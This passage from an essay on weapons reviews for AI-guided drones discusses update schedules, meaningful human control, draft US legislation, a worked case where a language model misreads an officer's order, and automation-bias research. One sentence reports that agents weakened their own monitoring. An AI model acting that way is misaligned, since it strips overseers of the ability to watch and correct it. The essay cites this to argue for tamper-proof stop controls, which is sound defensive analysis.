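Wood and Hamilton make the military case against freezing. They point to Ukraine, where forces have adapted platforms, software and electronic warfare within days, and call traditional review pipelines for AI systems "onerous at best and strategically disastrous at worst". If an enemy found a new way to disguise its tanks every four weeks, a drone that took 20 weeks to update would always be about five disguises behind.

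That argument is strongest for the recogniser, because enemies aim disguises at sensors. Its updates are also the easiest to check, since engineers can retrain it on new pictures and compare the old and new error counts within days. The argument is weaker for the language model. An enemy who puts tyres on its tanks hasn't changed how the model should turn an officer's order into a list of labels, and the vendor built the model's next version for all its customers, so that version may be no better at this task.

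An enemy with access to the same commercial model may find a phrase that misleads it, and freezing the model would give that enemy months to exploit the phrase. The army should therefore be able to replace the language model quickly, but it need not do so every eight weeks. It could update the recogniser often and the language model once or twice a year, as long as the approval lists them separately.

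Freezing a model at its reviewed version can lead to civilian deaths as well as lost military advantage, so a lawyer may be wrong to consider it the safe choice. The duty to take feasible precautions covers the choice of weapon. If an army has tested a version that mistakes fewer civilian lorries for military ones, and could easily install it, it would struggle to justify keeping the old version on the grounds that its review file is complete.

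Urgent updates need a faster review. When UK forces develop or alter a weapon very quickly in response to events on the battlefield, Ministry of Defence lawyers still review it, orally if necessary, and give fuller written advice afterwards. An oral review can save days of drafting but can't shorten the tests, so an oral approval should carry tighter conditions than a full one. The army could field a hastily retrained recogniser at once and require an operator to confirm every strike until testing was complete. That condition wouldn't help if the enemy had begun jamming the radio link, because the drones would then be flying without an operator.

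The army can also use the delay to test the new version on real orders, which are better evidence than orders invented by a test team. While the approved language model writes the descriptions that the drones use, the new version can receive the same orders and have its answers recorded but not acted on. With 500 drones and one order a day for each, eight weeks would produce 28,000 orders. Officers would need to look only at the orders on which the two versions differ. If that were 2 per cent, they would have 560 pairs to compare, about 19 hours' work at two minutes a pair. The comparison would miss mistakes that both versions make, so the army would still need a panel to mark a random sample of the answers that match.

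## What human control a review can require

Most of the safeguards suggested so far for the river drone rely on a person. An officer signs the target description before launch, and an operator confirms each strike while the radio link holds. A reviewer who wants to require these checks needs a rule that allows it and some reason to think the officer and operator would notice a mistake.

### Control and judgement

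"Meaningful human control" is one of two competing phrases that governments and campaigners use for the standard. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced it in 2013, and states debated it at the first UN meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. In a 2016 briefing, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes said it requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user about the weapon and its surroundings, a chance to intervene in time, and clear accountability.

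Meaningful human control has since gone from a niche idea among campaigners to a central norm, as Kgomosotho (2025) recounts in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*. Many states and several UN bodies have adopted the phrase, while others sharply disagree with it. The ICRC also used it in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November urging states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Six days later the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026).

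Since 2012, US Directive 3000.09 has used the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. This was partly deliberate. In 2018 the United States told the UN talks that the right level varies between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions within one weapon, and that judgement does not require manual control.

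Suppose an officer thinks carefully before launching the river drone, the link fails, and the drone attacks ten minutes later. An American lawyer could find that the officer had exercised judgement at launch. On Roff and Moyes's account, the officer's inability to intervene would count against the drone. Neither "appropriate" nor "meaningful" specifies how much human involvement is enough.

### When a reviewer may apply a standard

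A weapons review applies the international law that binds the state, and no weapons treaty in force requires meaningful human control. Kgomosotho explains that for a new term to become an obligation, states have to agree to it in a treaty or follow it consistently in the belief that the law requires it. The rules for interpreting existing treaties leave only limited room for new meanings. A customary rule is hard to establish because several military powers oppose the phrase. A reviewer therefore can't reject a weapon merely because it lacks meaningful human control.

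Existing rules still cover much of what a human-control requirement would. Article 57 of the Protocol requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people, to verify targets. If a weapon leaves them unable to do so, the reviewer can find that its expected use would break that rule, without mentioning control. The Citizen's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the ICRC called in August for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Applying such a ban would take less argument than relying on Article 57.

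A review can also require human control on the basis of national policy. An American reviewer can hold a weapon to the directive whatever international law requires, and a government that adopted meaningful human control as its policy could tell its reviewers to apply it. But a government can change its policy, and failing to meet a policy does not by itself make a weapon unlawful.

A narrow definition can also leave a policy with almost nothing to apply to. Lundgren and Wood cite British doctrine from 2017, which described autonomous systems as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The same document stated that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood think the definition served a political aim, and the Ministry of Defence has since softened it. Language models also make the old wording look odd, because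 a drone that takes typed orders arguably comes close to meeting it, while a missile that finds and attacks radars by itself does not.

### The Senate committee's list

In its June 2026 draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy, the US Senate Armed Services Committee tried to specify what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. The provisions largely follow a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and also borrow from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft keeps the directive's phrase and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It then lists features a system must have, most of which a reviewer could check on the river drone.

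| Feature in the committee's text | What a reviewer could check on the river drone |
|---|---|
| Supervision by human operators | How many drones one operator watches, and what happens when two need attention at once |
| Methods for intervention or termination | How long a stop command takes to work, measured in flight and under jamming |
| Fail-safe mechanisms for manual control | Whether an operator can steer the drone when the model or the planning software fails |
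| Adequate monitoring data | Whether the screen shows the camera picture and the actual target list, or only the model's summary |
| Records of target selection data and logic | Whether the log keeps the typed order, the model version, the list it wrote, and the picture and label behind each strike |

The text also requires compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy, which the legal review covers anyway.

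The supervision requirement is ambiguous for the drone's autonomous mode. If the system only has to allow for supervision, the mode meets the requirement, because an operator can watch the drone whenever the link works. If an operator must be able to supervise every attack, the mode does not meet it. The Pentagon would probably choose the first reading, since the committee also urged it to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

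Ordinary software follows rules that an investigator can read, so recording the "logic" behind a target is straightforward. For a language model, the log should hold everything needed to run the same order again, including the standing instructions and the randomness setting. The model's written reasoning is also worth keeping, but it may not match how the model produced the list of targets.

The list does not specify who must set the target description, an omission that matters most when the weapon's own model writes it. The list also omits limits on area and time, though the directive already requires a weapon to stay within such limits or stop. A reviewer of the river drone would have to add a requirement that a named officer approve the description and that nothing change it afterwards.

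The committee would also make the Pentagon's test office responsible for ensuring that these systems work as expected against enemies who adapt. That same year, the department proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. A central repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, so commanders could report problems such as dust disrupting a weapon.

These provisions had not become law by mid-October 2026. The committee voted 18 to 9 to advance the bill, which reached the Senate as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) on 15 June. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. A motion to begin considering the Senate bill was withdrawn the next day, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense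 Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the committee's. With no final 2027 act, negotiators could still change the list or drop it.

If the list survives, it will be harder to remove than a directive. The Senate Armed Services Committee describes the provision as putting the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into statute, so a defence secretary could not abolish it alone. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* describes a House amendment that would require the Pentagon to update its policy on AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions to use force. The amendment covers planning and target development, which Directive 3000.09 mostly leaves out. A final act with both provisions would cover far more uses of general-purpose models than either alone.

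### One order to the river drone

A switch or a map gives an officer a few definite choices, but a general-purpose model accepts instructions in ordinary language, which a person or a machine must interpret.

Suppose a flood has washed away a road bridge, and civilian engineers are replacing it with a bridging vehicle. They expect to finish at about 6 p.m. The officer in charge of the river drone has checked the area, knows about the engineers and wants to protect them. The officer types, "Leave the engineers alone until they're clear, then stop anything at the crossing."

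A colleague who had attended the morning briefing would know at once what the officer's instruction meant. Without that context, it has twelve possible readings. "Clear" could mean that the engineers have finished, have left the bridge or have left the area. "Stop" could mean attack or turn back, and "anything" could mean every vehicle or every enemy vehicle.

The drone's software can't check whether engineers are "clear", so the model has to turn the word into something the camera can detect. It writes a rule that attacks may begin once nothing has moved around the bridging vehicle for ten minutes. It also writes the officer a summary, in good English, saying that the drone will protect the engineers until they have left and then deny the crossing to the enemy. The officer recognises this as the intention and signs.

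At five o'clock the link fails, and the engineers sit down in the cab to eat. Ten minutes later the drone attacks their vehicle. The recogniser has correctly labelled it a bridging vehicle, a type of target that the reviewer allowed the drone to attack without confirmation. It is daylight, the vehicle is inside the marked area, and the 20 minutes have not run out. The officer did the check that the reviewer had relied on, but the model lost the result when it translated one word.

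Armies have long guarded against misunderstood orders by having the subordinate repeat the order back. This works less well with a language model, because it can paraphrase the order perfectly and still write a faulty list for the drone. The reviewer should require that the officer sign a version that ordinary software produces directly from the list the drone will follow. "Start: no movement for 10 minutes" would have read less well than the summary, but it would have alarmed the officer.

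The reviewer could also require attacks to begin at a clock time or on a separate command from a person, never on a condition the model has invented. The reviewer could require the model to ask a question when an order has several plausible readings. Testers can measure this by mixing ambiguous orders with plain ones and counting how often the model asks about each. If it asks about plain orders too, officers will start to dismiss its questions without reading them.

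A typed command to stop can also be misread. If an operator types "leave it for now" to cancel an attack, the model may treat the attack as postponed and include the target in its next plan. The stop command should therefore be a button whose signal goes straight to the software that releases the munition. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had weakened their own monitoring, which is another reason to keep the stop button and the log where the model can't alter them.

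### Whether officers would notice a mistake

Psychologists documented automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily, long before language models. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator. Those without a computer aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the important events, while those with a usually reliable aid responded correctly to only 59 per cent of the same events when the aid failed to alert them. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, while those with none were slightly averse to the AI's advice and experts were more balanced.

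Recent experiments with language models had similar results, and show that fluent text adds to the problem. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. They relied on the model more when it explained its answers, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

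In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people, secretly controlling whether an AI assistant gave right or wrong answers to reasoning puzzles. In the first, people with access to the assistant scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when its answers were right, and 15 points lower when its answers were wrong. The effect persisted under time pressure, and also when people were paid for correct answers and given feedback.

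Most people in these studies were not experts, so an officer might do better. The closest comparison is a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, who gave 44 doctors six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others. The trial was small, and diagnosing a patient on paper is not the same as approving a strike, but these were professionals who knew that the advice could be wrong.

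In the earlier fictional test, the river drone's model wrote 12 unlawful target descriptions in 400, and staff officers wrote 4. An officer who checks and signs the model's descriptions has to catch 8 of the 12 errors to match staff officers working without the model. The reviewer can't assume that officers will catch two-thirds of the errors, and should have the rate measured by testing officers and the model together.

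Testers should plant errors in the descriptions at a realistic rate, because people miss rare things more often. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner that used an artificial baggage-screening task, searchers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. To see how officers handle 100 errors at a rate of 3 per cent, testers need about 3,300 descriptions. At two minutes each, checking them takes about 111 hours, or 11 hours for each of ten officers. If the officers caught 67 of the 100 errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 76 per cent, which is precise enough to reveal a check that catches almost no errors.

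A reviewer can also require a minimum time for checking each target. An Israeli intelligence officer told +972 Magazine in 2024 that he spent about 20 seconds on each target at the stage when Lavender was proposing names, though the army says its analysts must check each one independently. At that speed, one person could approve 1,440 targets in an eight-hour shift. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the same person can approve 48, so a system that proposes 300 a day needs seven people. This requirement is easy to write and to audit from the log.

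Drinkall distinguishes systems that help commanders see the battlefield from planning tools that propose courses of action, and argues that planning tools change the range of decisions a commander considers. A commander who picks one of a model's three plans controls that choice, but not which options the model left out, such as delaying an attack until the market closes. One remedy is for officers to write down their own plan before they see the model's. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. People also liked those designs least, so an army would have to enforce their use.

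Officers also need to keep the skill they are supposed to apply. An officer who hasn't written a target description for two years will be worse at spotting a bad one, so the reviewer could require officers to write a minimum number by hand each month. The Senate committee's bill would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects essential warfighting skills and to make a senior official responsible.

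### Whether a person must control every strike

Some governments and campaigners hold that an attack without adequate human control is unlawful even if it turns out well. Their legal argument starts from the fact that distinction, proportionality and precautions are duties of people, who must judge changing circumstances. A second argument is that when many people and machines contribute to a decision, nobody clearly answers for it, which philosophers call a "responsibility gap". In the case of the engineers' vehicle, the officer signed a reasonable order, the contractor tuned a model that passed its tests, and no operator was watching, so an investigator might struggle to blame anyone.

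On the other view, IHL requires attackers to protect civilians but lets them choose how. A person can't always confirm each engagement. If a dozen missiles were approaching a ship, for example, some would hit it before an operator could approve firing at each one. The United States also argued in 2018 that autonomy could spare civilians, because a robot has no life to protect and so need not fire early in self-defence, and because software could identify targets more accurately than a frightened soldier.

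Suppose tests show that operators watching a grainy picture wrongly approve attacks on 5 civilian vehicles in 1,000, while the drone acting alone wrongly attacks 2. If the law requires an operator to confirm each strike, the army must use the method that kills more civilians. If confirmation is only one of several ways to comply with the law, the duty to take feasible precautions may favour letting the drone attack without it. Reviewers should take this argument seriously, even if it sounds convenient for arms manufacturers.

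This depends entirely on the two error rates, though, and the army has to measure both in the conditions where it will fight. A low average can hide a fault that makes every drone fail at the same time. The comparison is easiest for a narrow recogniser or a missile interceptor. No comparable evidence supports letting a language model interpret an officer's order unchecked.

The two sides disagree less about attacks on objects than their public positions suggest. The ICRC's proposed rules would let autonomous weapons attack tanks and warships, within limits, without a person confirming every strike. The United States accepts that people must make judgements and answer for them. A reviewer on either side could approve the ship's defences and reject a drone that begins attacking on a condition its own model generated.

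They remain far apart on weapons that target people. In August 2026 Spoljaric and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that the world was very near a "moral red line", beyond which machines would select people as targets on their own (The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons*, 2026). If the objection is moral in this sense, improving accuracy doesn't resolve it, and a reviewer has nothing to measure. Without a treaty, the reviewer could rely only on the Martens Clause, whose legal force is disputed.
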